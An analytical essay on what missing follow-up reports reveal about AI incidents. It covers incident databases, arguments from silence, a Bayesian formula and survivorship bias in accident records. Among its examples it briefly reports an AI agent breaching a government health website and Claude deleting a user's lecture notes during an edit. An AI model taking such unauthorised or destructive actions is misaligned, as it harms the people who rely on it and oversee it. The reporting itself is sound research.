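# What missing follow-up says about an AI incident

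## AI incidents, the databases that record them, and what counts as follow-up

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or allegedly did. Examples include robotaxi collisions, wrongful arrests after a false face match, chatbots that encouraged self-harm and frauds with cloned voices. Since 2018, several organisations have kept public lists of such events, mostly drawn from news stories. The lists cover how incidents began better than how they ended. Many incidents get a few days of coverage, after which a reader can find nothing on whether a court ruled, the developer fixed the system or anyone else was harmed.

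In 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition, and 30 more received treatment at the scene. Officials later gave the robot as the cause. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, uses this accident as an example. Amazon's annual reports of February 2018 and February 2019, the last before the accident and the first after it, mention no harm from AI.

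The omission from Amazon's annual report shows only that the company did not present this kind of harm to investors as a material risk. The law requires a company to include only the risks that a reasonable investor would think important, so the omission is almost no evidence about the workers. They may have recovered, leaving nothing to add. Amazon may have changed the robots and told nobody, paid compensation under a private agreement, or dealt with a safety inspector who opened a file and closed it again. The report is consistent with all of these possibilities. Anyone who wanted to know about the workers would have to look in court dockets, inspection records and local newspapers, each of which has its own gaps.

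### Reports, developments and follow-ups

A report is one published item about an incident, such as a news article or a court filing. A development is something that happens after the first report, such as a lawsuit, a settlement, an investigation, a repair or further harm. A follow-up is a later report of a development or of how the matter ended.

An Australian case shows the difference between a development and follow-up. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached the website of an Australian health department. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese afterwards announced a new AI safety regulator, and the story appears under 10 November 2026 in *AIM*, an AI news monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The decision to set up a regulator is the development, and the news coverage of it is the follow-up. If the government had only tightened its own security and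 not announced it, there would have been a development but no follow-up.

To tell whether an AI incident received follow-up, one needs the dates and contents of the reports about it as well as their number. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, downloaded one of the main databases on 10 March 2025 and found 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. Each incident had between 1 and 58 reports, with an average of about five, but several reports do not necessarily mean sustained attention. If thirty outlets rewrite the same wire story in one afternoon, they produce thirty reports and no follow-up. The only follow-up to an incident may be a single local article published two years later.

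Some first reports already include the outcome. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed the case of William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago. Anthropic's Claude had deleted a year's worth of his lecture notes during a routine edit, and the same entry records that the files were later recovered. Because the outcome is already on record, a lack of later reports would leave out little.

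*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the questions of when an incident begins and ends, and whether repeats of the same failure are one incident or several. The answers determine what can count as follow-up. Allmendinger and colleagues use a broad rule from the AI Incident Database. They treat a single harmful event or uninterrupted episode as one incident, and any later investigation, lawsuit, fine or recall as part of it, so a lawsuit is follow-up. Where a list gives the lawsuit its own entry, the older entry can look abandoned even though the case continued. In November 2026, for example, the OECD's monitor carried an entry on the EU border agency's suit against IBM, Atos and Leonardo over repeated failures in a biometric border system, a suit that came late in a longer dispute.

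### Three public databases

The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, an organisation that exists to maintain it. Its founders were thinking of aviation, where shared records of failures help engineers avoid repeating them, and the AIID's *About* page still gives that purpose. Volunteers and staff submit reports, and editors sort them into incidents. The working definition covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment that implicates an AI system. Because the harm need only be alleged, an entry requires no finding by a court or an investigator, and an incident that receives no further reports may remain an allegation permanently.

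AIID incidents are numbered, so the latest number roughly indicates the database's size. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a post by the database's lead editor, puts the last number at 1618 at the end of July 2026, after 148 additions in three months. The numbering has since reached at least 1783, an incident listed on the database's *Large language model developers* page. The latest number has stayed close to the count of incidents, though the two differ slightly. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found 1,460 incidents in mid-2026, when the numbering had just passed 1,470.

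The number of reports behind those incidents is less settled. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats a tracker's figure of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Mengesha and colleagues worked from a copy with 6,787 reports for 1,405 incidents. Thirty-nine extra incidents can hardly account for almost 1,300 extra reports, so the two counts probably used different rules. The difference matters here because the reports include follow-ups.

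The AIAAIC Repository takes its name from "AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies". *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on systems for reporting AI flaws, attributes the repository to independent researchers, and AIAAIC describes itself as an independent, open initiative in the public interest. Its editors select entries by hand, according to a comparison of such databases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Its scope is wider than the AIID's because it also covers controversies, as well as algorithms and automation that few people would call AI.

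AIAAIC's welcome sheet gives no total. An old description, reproduced in beSpacific's *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, puts it at more than 1,000 entries, which is only a minimum. A better guide comes from Allmendinger and colleagues, who found 2,872 distinct incidents across the AIID and AIAAIC from January 2016 to early September 2026, after removing duplicates. The AIID had somewhat more than 1,600 at that point, so AIAAIC must have supplied roughly 1,200 that the AIID lacked. AIAAIC's full list is longer because some events appear in both databases.

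The third database is the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). The OECD, an intergovernmental body, warns users not to present the monitor's contents as its official views. Software collects and classifies the news stories. AIM is by far the largest of the three, with about 18,935 entries when the newest was dated 10 November 2026. That total includes both incidents, which the OECD defines as events that have led to harm (for instance to health, property, infrastructure or legal rights), and hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm but have not. In mid-2026 Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards.

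Hazards need to be removed from AIM before counting the entries that lack a follow-up. One entry from November 2026, for example, is about a forecast by the head of Germany's employment agency that AI may cost the country 800,000 jobs over 15 years. A forecast can't lead to a victim, a repair or a lawsuit, so including it would inflate the count of incidents without follow-up. Allmendinger and colleagues screened AIM as it stood on 8 September 2026, removing entries without actual harm, merging duplicates and excluding incidents already in the other two databases. This left 6,129 incidents, about a third of AIM's headline total two months later.

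All three lists depend mainly on the press, which is why *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) pools them into a single collection of 9,705 news articles. The AIID also accepts legal filings, academic papers and social media posts, but an event that leaves no public document cannot enter any of the three lists.

### Three kinds of silence

In the strict sense, silence means that a stated search found no follow-up by a stated date. In the Amazon case, the search covered annual reports and the date was 1 February 2019. A search of New Jersey newspapers up to 2026 might well have a different result. People also use the word for incidents that never became public and for organisations that make no comment, and each of these calls for different inferences.

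An incident that never becomes public has no first report to follow up. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Somebody has to detect the harm and recognise an AI system as its cause. A record has to survive and reach a person who will report it. Then the database has to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Whichever stage fails, outsiders see only that there is no entry. Their example is a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes, in a country where English is not the main language. The harm is real but thinly spread, no claimant can afford to pursue it, and the lender replaces the system before anyone has named the pattern. They warn against treating such missing data as an absence of harm. AIAAIC defines an incident as an event that "becomes public", so an unpublished one does not count as missing from its database.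 A legal duty to report does not necessarily help the public either, since the EU and California both require certain incident reports to authorities without requiring anybody to publish them.

Sometimes an incident is missing from a database only because it has not been listed yet. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both the date the harm began and the date under which a database listed it, the median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the incidents had gaps of 485 days or more. A wrongful arrest in Maryland in June 2021 did not receive its AIID number until mid-2026.

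Silence in the strict sense means that a first report exists but no later one turns up. Nothing further may have happened, something may have happened that nobody published, or somebody may have published it in a place or language that the search did not reach. Atherton's account of Kosovo shows how much the last possibility matters. Reports of manipulated election videos led him to local coverage, and working backwards through it, he found earlier incidents that had received little or no attention from media abroad. Those were first reports, but a court ruling or an apology in the same newspapers would be just as hard to see from outside the country.

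Other incidents have plenty of later reports, but the responsible organisation has published nothing. An official response is a public acknowledgement of the incident by the organisation that built or used the system. Richards and colleagues add that it has to be proactive and direct, and only 48 of the 962 incidents in their copy of the AIID had one on file. Newspapers can cover a family's lawsuit and a judge's ruling while the developer publishes nothing about the incident on its own website. A reader who checked only that website would think an ongoing dispute was over.

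An official response can also come with the news of an incident. In November 2026 AIM listed a case at South Korea's Public Procurement Service, where an employee had uploaded face photographs of 189 evaluation committee members to ChatGPT. By then the authorities had notified the people affected, reported the breach and taken steps to prevent another. A lack of later articles about this case would be weak grounds for suspicion.

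### How an incident can end

An incident can have more than one of the endings in the table. For example, a company can repair a system, settle with one victim and see the same failure injure another.

| Ending | Usual public trace |
|---|---|
| No further harm | None, unless the first report already covered the outcome |
| Quiet repair | None, unless the company issues a notice or a recall |
| Settlement | If there was a lawsuit, often the fact that it ended, but seldom the terms; if there was none, usually nothing |
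| Investigation closed | Varies: some authorities publish their findings, others close the file without notice |
| Trial | A judgment or verdict on the public record, which the press may or may not cover |
| Recurrence | New reports, often under a separate database entry |

Only a trial routinely produces a public document. For example, AIM's entry on Christopher Woolcott, who used ChatGPT to forge the papers for a fake £154 million takeover bid in Britain, gives both his conviction and his suspended sentence. The first four endings can all leave an empty record, and they range from the harmless (nothing else happened) to the serious (an injured person accepted money to keep quiet).

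Published investigations can reveal a great deal about an incident. Richards and colleagues cite the first crash in which an autonomous vehicle killed a pedestrian. Regulators published reports on it, and a later study drew on them to identify 24 separate sources of risk, both organisational and technical. It helped that transport accidents have established investigators. For most incidents in the AIID, no such report is available.

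Recurrence is the outcome that a reader of the database can most easily miss. On 22 March 2026 a Serve Robotics delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter in Chicago, and two days later a robot from another company, Coco, did the same. The AIID lists these separately as Incidents 1567 and 1568, but it groups the cases of Waymo robotaxis driving into closed freeway construction zones in Arizona and California as Incident 1547. Both choices are defensible, but someone who reads only the reports under Incident 1567 will not learn from them about the second crash.

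## When silence counts as evidence

Someone who finds one news story about a delivery robot's crash, and no later coverage, may conclude that nobody was badly hurt. Historians call this an argument from silence, which means inferring that an event probably did not happen because a source that would have mentioned it did not. Such an argument can be very strong or nearly worthless, depending on how likely the source was to mention the event if it had happened. Most philosophical work on it deals with ancient texts, but the reasoning applies to AI incidents with few changes.

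### Lange's conditions

In 1966 John Lange asked whether an argument from silence could ever be conclusive. He took his conditions from handbooks of historical method, and Duncan (2012), in *The Curious Silence of the Dog and Paul of Tarsus*, lists them:

- a document survives that does not mention the event;
- its author intended to list every event of that kind;
- the author could not have overlooked the event if it had occurred.

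No newspaper intends to list every lawsuit, settlement and repair that follows an AI incident, so press coverage cannot meet these conditions. A court docket comes closer because the clerk has to enter the filings and rulings in a case. If a docket contains no judgment, that is good evidence that the court has not issued one. But the docket would not show whether a company paid someone before anybody sued.

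Even a source that usually records a certain kind of event can miss one. The blog post *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* (2022) cites the medieval annals of Bergen, Norway, which mention several fires but not a major one around 1225–30 that archaeologists discovered. Nobody knows why the annals omit it.

Lange concluded that arguments from silence can suggest something but never prove it. He wanted a historian and a probability logician to work together on measuring how strong a given argument is, though he doubted that they would find the numbers. Milstead (2018), in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, quotes his reason: a historical event may be the only one of its kind, so there is no frequency to use in estimating how likely a writer was to hear of it. Such estimates are easier for AI incidents because the databases hold thousands of them, so researchers can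 at least try to count how often a known lawsuit or recall reached the press.

### Which way silence points, and how far

*A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) uses Bayesian reasoning, in which a person gives a hypothesis a probability before looking at the evidence (the prior) and revises it afterwards. One example is a cabin in the snow. Bear tracks are more likely if a bear has visited than if none has. In each case the probabilities of tracks and of no tracks add up to one, so a lack of tracks is more likely if no bear has visited. A person who looks for tracks and finds none should therefore think a visit less likely than before, whatever their prior, unless they were already certain.

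The argument works only if somebody has looked. A person who stays indoors will see no tracks whether or not a bear came. Whoever looks also has to consider everything else they know. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally likely with or without a bear, so it isn't evidence either way. Similarly, if a company settles every injury claim under a non-disclosure agreement before anyone sues, the public record will look much the same whether or not anyone was injured.

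Stephens shows whether a failed search should raise or lower our confidence in a belief, but acknowledges that he does not show by how much. Duncan objects that Bayes's theorem cannot produce a number without numerical inputs, which have to come from an expert's judgement.

Timothy McGrew's 2014 analysis, which Milstead sets out, makes that judgement easier by splitting it into three questions. If the event happened, how likely is it that the author noticed it? If he noticed it, how likely is it that he wrote it down? If he wrote it down, how likely is it that the record survived and that historians know of it? Multiplying the three answers gives a rough probability that a record of the event would exist today. Strictly, this is a minimum, since a record might also have reached us in some other way.

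Because the probabilities of the three steps are multiplied, silence is much weaker evidence when each step is only fairly likely. For someone who starts at 0.5 on whether the event happened, silence raises the probability that it did not happen to 0.79 if each step has a probability of 0.9, but to less than 0.6 if each step has a probability of 0.67.

McGrew thinks the weakest step in most arguments from silence is the assumption that a record would very probably exist if the event had happened. The other assumption, that no record would exist if the event had not happened, is seldom a problem because people rarely record events that did not occur. Another blog post, *Arguments from Silence* (2024), reproduces a passage in which he notes that an argument from silence has no upper limit on its strength, but has very little force when the chance that the event would leave a record is below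 about one half. Below one half, silence can at most double the odds against the event, so a 50% chance that it did not happen would rise to at most 67%.

People easily overestimate the chance that an event would have been recorded. Pliny the Younger described the eruption of Vesuvius in two letters, and neither mentions that it destroyed Pompeii and Herculaneum. Eusebius's life of the emperor Constantine leaves out the deaths of Constantine's wife and son. McGrew remarks that a reader who did not know of this omission might open the book curious to see how Eusebius would handle the affair. "Hindsight alters our expectations", he writes. It can also affect how people judge AI incidents. They may decide that the press would never have covered an outcome once a search has found nothing, or that a story was always going to come out once a scandal has broken. An estimate made before the search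 is less affected by hindsight.

### "I would have heard about it by now"

Most people who draw conclusions from silence rely on the news as a whole rather than on a particular document. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg studied this habit in a chapter titled *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). According to Gerken's *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others* (2012), Goldberg connects this habit to how reliably a person's community covers the matter.

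Bayruns García, in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*, explains the conditions with the example of Victoria, who works in Manhattan. She overhears a colleague say that Canada has declared war on the United States, and she rejects the claim because she would have heard. For her belief to count as knowledge, Goldberg requires that:

- some source exists that tends to report such things;
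- the source reliably finds them out and publishes them;
- enough time has passed for it to do so;
- Victoria has not come across a report;
- she would have come across one if the source had published it.

To count as knowledge, the belief must also be true, and not merely by luck. For it to be justified, Victoria must be sensitive to how her community gathers and spreads news, so that her expectations match its actual reliability. She can then be justified and still be wrong, if Canada has declared war and her normally dependable newspapers have failed to report it.

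The contrasting example is Jim, a white industrial worker in Detroit in the mid-1980s. A colleague tells him that the police keep stopping Black drivers in his neighbourhood for no good reason. Jim has seen nothing about it in the *Detroit Free Press*, so he decides that it isn't true. The claim is true in the example, but prejudice has kept it out of the sources he trusts. Jim reasons just as Victoria does, but he wrongly assumes that his sources would have reported the stops.

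A newspaper's silence can therefore justify the inference on one subject but not on another. Bayruns García gives sport as an example of a safe subject, since the *New York Times* would have reported it if the New York Yankees had moved to Connecticut. Among AI incidents, a fatal robotaxi crash may be more like the Yankees example, and a family wrongly refused a benefit may be more like the drivers in Detroit. Someone who knows only that a newspaper is generally good can't tell which kind of case they have.

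### A working formula

Goldberg's conditions translate fairly directly into numbers. Suppose that an incident can end in only two ways. Either a serious development follows, such as a further injury or a lawsuit, or the ending is harmless. The calculation then needs four quantities:

- **p**, the probability of a serious development, as judged before the search;
- **c**, the coverage, or the probability that a report of such a development would ever appear where the searcher looks;
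- **F(t)**, the share of those eventual reports that appear by time t;
- **q**, the probability that a harmless ending would itself have led to an announcement by then.

The existence of a source, its reliability and the searcher's chance of coming across its reports all go into c. Goldberg's requirement that enough time has passed becomes F(t). His list has nothing that corresponds to q, because nobody expects a newspaper to announce that Canada has not declared war. But companies and regulators do sometimes announce that a problem turned out to be minor or that they have fixed it.

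If a serious development occurs, the searcher will find a report by time t with probability c × F(t). A report has to appear at some point, and it has to appear early enough. The probability of silence is therefore 1 − cF(t). If the ending is harmless, the probability of silence is 1 − q. Bayes's theorem multiplies the odds before the search by the ratio of these two probabilities:

odds of a serious development after silence = p/(1 − p) × (1 − cF(t))/(1 − q)

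Odds of x correspond to a probability of x/(1 + x). The inputs below are illustrative, not measured. The example starts with p = 0.4, so 400 of 1,000 imagined incidents have a serious development and 600 end harmlessly.

| Situation | c | F(t) | q | Serious, no report | Harmless, no report | Probability of a serious development after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good coverage, long wait | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0 | 58 | 600 | 0.09 |
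| Poor coverage, long wait | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 | 324 | 600 | 0.35 |
| Good coverage, short wait | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 292 | 600 | 0.33 |
| Poor coverage, long wait, harmless endings often announced | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.6 | 324 | 240 | 0.57 |

With good coverage and a long wait, 342 of the 400 serious developments have produced a report. The other 58 make up about 9% of the 658 silent incidents, so silence is strong evidence that nothing serious followed. With poor coverage, only 76 of the 400 have produced a report, and silence lowers the probability of a serious development only from 40% to 35%. A reader who found silence equally reassuring in both cases would greatly underestimate the risk in the second.

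In the last row the probability rises because 360 of the 600 harmless endings have been announced, while the serious developments are as hard to see as before. Most of the incidents that still have no follow-up are therefore serious. Silence from a watchman who shouts only when he sees an intruder is reassuring, but silence from one who also calls out every hour that all is well is a reason to check on him. Silence is likewise a reason to investigate when a company publishes a note whenever it fixes a fault but settles injury claims in private.

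In general, silence makes a serious development less likely when cF(t) is greater than q, and more likely when cF(t) is less than q. When the two are equal, silence doesn't change the probability. Stephens's condition about the bear tracks amounts to the same comparison, because it requires that what the searcher hopes to find be more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.

The last row is also easy to abuse, since anybody who distrusts a company can claim that it would have announced good news. In *Objective Evidence and Absence*, Strevens (2008) describes a rule that limits such claims. Under this rule, which he calls the risk principle, an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis must also be able to count against it. So a person who would treat both a lawsuit and a lack of news as signs of serious harm has to name another result that would have reassured them, and give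 a reason to think it was likely. A good reason would be a list of the company's past announcements about minor faults, rather than a general suspicion of the company.

The result also depends on the prior. If serious developments follow only 5% of incidents of some kind, the inputs in the last row raise the probability to just under 10%, so a serious development is more likely given the silence but still probably didn't happen. The prior should be based on details in the first report, such as the severity of the injury or whether the victim had hired a lawyer. It must not already take the silence into account, or the searcher will count the silence twice.

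Duncan's objection about where the numbers come from remains. Milstead answers it by trying the highest and lowest values that a reasonable person could accept, which works quite well here. Suppose somebody is sure only that c lies between 0.2 and 0.9, with a long wait and no announcements of harmless endings. The result then lies between 0.09 and 0.35, a wide range but entirely below the 0.4 they started with. If q could also be anything from 0 to 0.6, the range runs from 0.09 to 0.57, and they can't tell whether to raise or lower their estimate. Finding out how the company usually behaves after a harmless incident may then help more than another hour of searching the news.

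### When the report may still come

Statisticians call an observation censored when it stops before the outcome is known. If a medical trial closes after two years and a patient is still alive, the researchers know that she survived at least two years, but not how long she will live. Recording her as cured would be a serious mistake. An incident with no follow-up after three weeks is also censored. The searcher has learned little except that any report will take longer than three weeks.

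Strevens gives the example of an expedition sent to find fossils of an intermediate species. If it completes its digging and finds none, that is some evidence against the species having existed. If it has not come back yet, or its truck broke down on the way, nobody should conclude anything about the species. Likewise, F(t) and q in the formula are both zero at the start, so a belief of 0.4 stays at 0.4.

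The two middle rows of the table give almost the same probability, 0.35 and 0.33, but they call for different responses. With good coverage and a short wait, 252 of the 892 silent incidents will still produce a report, so waiting longer helps a great deal. If the silence lasts until F(t) reaches 0.95, the probability drops to 0.09. With poor coverage and a long wait, only 4 of the 924 silent incidents will ever produce a report, and waiting for those leaves the probability at 0.35. The other 320 serious developments will never appear in the places already being searched, so finding them requires looking elsewhere.

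How quickly F(t) rises has to be estimated from data. Allmendinger and colleagues report a median delay of 117 days before an incident is listed, with a quarter of incidents taking 485 days or more, but these figures cover only the first listing, not later developments. If later developments took equally long to appear, F(t) would be about 0.5 after four months and 0.75 after sixteen. With c = 0.9, p = 0.4 and q = 0, the probability of a serious development would then be 0.27 after four months of silence and 0.18 after sixteen, which is too high to dismiss even with very good coverage.

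The true delays may well be longer, for two reasons. Measurements include only reports that have already arrived, so the slowest ones are missing and F(t) comes out too high, especially for recent incidents. If t runs from the first report of the incident, F(t) also has to account for the time before the development happens, not just the reporting delay afterwards. For example, a victim may wait two years before suing, and a newspaper that covers the lawsuit on the day of filing will still have published no follow-up during those two years.

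### Silent sources that depend on each other

A search usually covers several sources, and how much their combined silence adds to the silence of one depends on whether they could have missed the story independently. Suppose a searcher checks ten news outlets, each with a 0.5 probability of reporting a serious development. If the outlets work independently, the probability that all ten miss it is 0.5^10, or about one in a thousand. With p = 0.4, plenty of time and q = 0, their silence would reduce the probability of a serious development to less than 0.001.

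If all ten outlets instead print whatever one wire service sends them, each still has a probability of 0.5 of reporting a serious development, but they all miss it whenever the wire service does. The probability that all ten are silent after a serious development is then 0.5, the same as for one outlet, so ten silent outlets are no more evidence than one. The probability of a serious development falls only to 0.25.

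Real outlets are somewhere in between. If each of the ten also had a 5% chance of finding the story through its own reporting, the probability that all of them miss it would be about 0.30, and the probability of a serious development would be about 0.17. That is lower than 0.25 but still far above 0.001, so assuming independence is a poor approximation even when the outlets are only partly dependent.

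*Arguments from Silence* criticises McGrew for considering one author at a time. It argues that real events leave traces by several routes, and that if the routes are independent, the chance that all of them fail shrinks quickly as routes are added. This is correct, and a good reason to prefer a court docket, an injury register and a local newspaper to three national news sites. But the argument depends heavily on the routes being independent, and a single confidential settlement can keep the same injury out of all three. Outlets can also share a blind spot even when they don't get their news from the same supplier. If the prejudice in Bayruns García's example affected every newspaper in Detroit, Jim would have learned little more from reading five of them than from reading one.

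Sources can also depend on each other in a chain, where one can repeat only what another has recorded. Milstead examines a Victorian case in which Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, did not know the gospels of Luke and John. Papias's own books are lost, so Cassels relied on the church historian Eusebius, who had read Papias and does not report that he mentioned either gospel. Cassels's critic J. B. Lightfoot pointed out that this treats Eusebius's silence as proof that Papias was silent too.

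McGrew's three questions now apply to both men, so there are six probabilities to multiply. Milstead gives Cassels generous figures for most of them, but thinks it unlikely that either writer would have recorded the fact, since it lay outside the purpose of both. His figures multiply to about 0.036, so silence would move someone from an even bet to only 0.51.

The lack of later reports in a database entry is second-hand evidence, because a development appears there only if a journalist learns of it and publishes it, and an editor then finds the article and adds it. If a journalist publishes the development with probability 0.6, and an editor then adds the article with probability 0.5, the database will include it with a probability of only 0.3. Searching the newspapers directly avoids relying on the editor, but a second database that draws on the same newspapers would still miss anything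 they didn't publish.

### "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence"

People often answer arguments from silence with the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence." Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it in June 2002 about the failure of United Nations inspectors to find weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?* traces the wording to 1895, when the geologist Thomas Sheppard credited it to a colleague, Dugald Bell. Two years later, Bell himself argued from absence against a rival theory that the sea had once covered the land and drifting ice had dropped boulders there. He said such a sea would have left several kinds of traces all over the country, so where some were missing, others would remain.

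Taken literally, the slogan is false whenever cF(t) is greater than q. For example, after a search with good coverage and a long wait, silence lowers the probability from 0.40 to 0.09. The slogan is true when cF(t) equals q, because silence then leaves the probability unchanged. It is also true when cF(t) is smaller than q, as in the last row of the table, because silence is then evidence that something serious did happen, though people who use the slogan seldom have this reason in mind.

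According to Brewer, Sober explains its popularity by saying that people see no harm in treating a very small difference as none. The search with poor coverage is one example, since a fall from 0.40 to 0.35 will rarely change what anybody does. The coelacanth is another. Palaeontologists believed this fish had been extinct since the Cretaceous because they had found no fossils of it in later rocks, but somebody caught a live one off South Africa in 1938. Fossils are so rare that a species can survive for a very long time without leaving any that people find.

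Strevens, by contrast, thinks people who use the slogan mean objective evidence, the kind whose weight everybody has to accept. If the expedition brings back a fossil of the intermediate species, the species existed, whatever anyone thought beforehand. If it brings back nothing, people can agree that this is evidence against the species having existed but disagree about how strong that evidence is, because they disagree about how likely a fossil was to form and be found. Without agreement on its strength, they cannot decide whether the species never existed or nobody has dug enough.

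This is a fair description of many disputes about AI incidents. A court ruling on file proves to everyone that a court ruled, but after a long silence, two people who put coverage at 0.9 and 0.2 will arrive at 0.09 and 0.35 respectively, without either making an error in reasoning. However, people can measure coverage of AI incidents, at least roughly, by taking developments they know of from court or regulatory records and checking how many the press reported. Strevens's objection is weaker to the extent that they do this.

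*When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), a benchmark, tests whether language models can tell when an absence justifies a negative answer and when it leaves the matter unknown. Those two labels work for a complete list, such as a passenger manifest, but they are too coarse for an incident without follow-up, because probabilities of 0.09 and 0.35 would both get the same label, either "no" or "unknown".

Brewer adds that silence is worth taking seriously even where it is weak evidence, because it can raise useful questions. Geologists disagree about when the Earth's plates began to move, partly because certain rocks that form at plate boundaries are missing from older layers. Treating the gap as meaningful has led them to ask whether erosion could have destroyed the rocks, or whether a hotter Earth would have produced them at all. For an AI incident, the equivalent question is how a serious injury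 could have left no public trace. Perhaps the victim settled before suing, or a regulator opened a file and did not publish it. Each possibility suggests a person to call or a record to request. That is a good reason to keep looking, but a probability estimate of 0.35 should not change until somebody does.

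## Survivorship and under-reporting in accident records

Estimating coverage, the c in the formula, by counting how many known outcomes reached the press overstates it, because people mostly learn of an outcome when somebody reports it. This is survivorship bias, the error of assuming that the cases that passed some filter are like the ones that didn't. Researchers who study aircraft, road crashes and hospitals have dealt with this problem for decades, and some have measured how much their records miss.

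### Wald's returning aircraft

The best-known example comes from the Second World War. In the popular story, the US military wants to armour its bombers where returning planes have the most bullet holes. The mathematician Abraham Wald objects that the armour should go where the holes are fewest, because planes hit there did not come back. In *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, Casselman compared this story with the sources and found very little evidence for its best parts. Wald's memoranda contain no advice about armour. The closest support is a later note by his colleague W. Allen Wallis, who recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts with the most hits, and that Wald devised ways to estimate how vulnerable each part was.

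The memoranda, which were not published until 1980, are more useful here than the legend because they show what Wald needed to know. Their publisher, the research centre CNA, notes that analysts later used the method on data from the Korean and Vietnam wars. In *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*, Wald (1980) works through an invented mission of 400 planes. 240 return without a hit, 68 with one hit, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. The other 41 do not return.

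Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down every lost plane, and that a hit is equally dangerous however many came before it. Let q be the probability that a plane survives a hit. The 68 planes that came back with one hit are then the survivors of about 68/q planes that were due to take exactly one, the 29 with two hits are the survivors of about 29/q², and so on. Together these groups must make up the 160 planes that did not return unharmed:

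68/q + 29/q² + 12/q³ + 10/q⁴ = 160

The solution is about 0.85, so a single hit brings a plane down about 15% of the time. To find out which hits are the dangerous ones, Wald compares the locations of the 202 hits on the returning planes with the surface area of each part.

| Part | Share of surface | Share of hits on returning planes | Probability that one hit brings the plane down |
|---|---|---|---|
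| Engines | 27% | 19% | 0.39 |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 0.05 |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 0.15 |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 0.02 |

If bullets land evenly, the engines should take 27% of the hits, but they have only 19% of the hits on returning planes. Multiplying the overall probability of surviving a hit, 0.85, by 0.193/0.269 gives a probability of 0.61 that a plane survives an engine hit. The fuselage has the most holes on returning planes, but a hit there is rarely fatal.

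This step works only because Wald has separate information about where bullets land on all the planes, including the lost ones. In his example, a plane has two areas, and every hit on the returning planes is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal, but the returning planes would look the same in both cases. Wald suggests working out the true pattern of hits from how the guns scatter their fire, or firing dummy bullets and recording where they land.

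A list of AI incidents provides only part of the information Wald had. The first reports correspond to the planes that took off, and the incidents with follow-up correspond to the planes that came back. But Wald could count every missing plane as a loss, whereas an incident without follow-up may have ended harmlessly. The nearest equivalent of dummy bullets would be to investigate a sample of incidents fully, whether or not the press kept covering them.

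### Filters in accident records

The voluntary US Aviation Safety Reporting System accepts reports of unsafe events and hazards from pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, maintenance technicians and others (Dixon and Frase, 2024, *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*). A pilot who dies in a crash cannot file a report, so pilots' accounts of their own mistakes come only from survivors. If 100 pilots report escaping ice by descending, this does not show that descending usually works, because any pilots who descended and died sent no report. A second US system covers much of this gap by requiring operators to report all significant accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them.

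A file of fatal crashes has the opposite filter, because it leaves out crashes that everyone survived. Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, estimate that seat belts prevented 14,653 deaths in the United States in 2019, when 36,500 people died in crashes. The people saved by belts appear in such a file only if someone else died in the same crash.

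Accident records that include only deaths can be badly misleading. Suppose 10,000 people are in equally severe crashes and 9,000 of them are wearing seat belts. If 5% of those with belts and 10% of those without them die, the records will contain 450 people with belts and 100 without. Someone who saw only these records might conclude that belts are useless because 82% of the dead wore them, even though belts saved 450 lives.

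Records of AI failures have a similar gap. *The Agent Incident Registry*, which catalogues failures of AI agents, acknowledges that successful safeguards seldom lead to a report. Its counts also depend on who publishes, because one independent research site supplies the largest block of records and vendors with mature disclosure programmes are more visible. It therefore warns that its counts do not estimate how often agents fail or how risky a vendor is. Follow-up records call for the same caution, since a company that publishes its repairs can appear to have had more problems than one that publishes nothing.

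### How much goes unreported

Road crashes are easier to measure than most accidents because researchers can ask drivers directly. A telephone survey sponsored by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, and completed in 2010 collected data on 2,299 crashes, including 697 that nobody had reported to the police. After weighting the answers, the researchers estimated that about 30% of crashes go unreported, compared with 47% in a similar survey in 1981.

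Even surveys can miss many crashes. Blincoe and colleagues found far more claims for damaged vehicles in insurance records than surveys or police data suggested, and they raised their estimates accordingly. They estimated that 14.2 million crashes occurred in 2019 and that 53% of them were missing from police files. Some drivers in these missing crashes did call the police, but in many states officers need not file a report if the damage is below a threshold, which ranges from $300 in Arizona to $3,000 in Hawaii and Vermont.

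| Outcome | Share missing from US police files, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Crashes with damage only | 60% |
| People with minor injuries | 34% |
| People with moderate injuries | 27% |
| People with serious injuries | 6% |
| People with severe, critical or fatal injuries | 0% |

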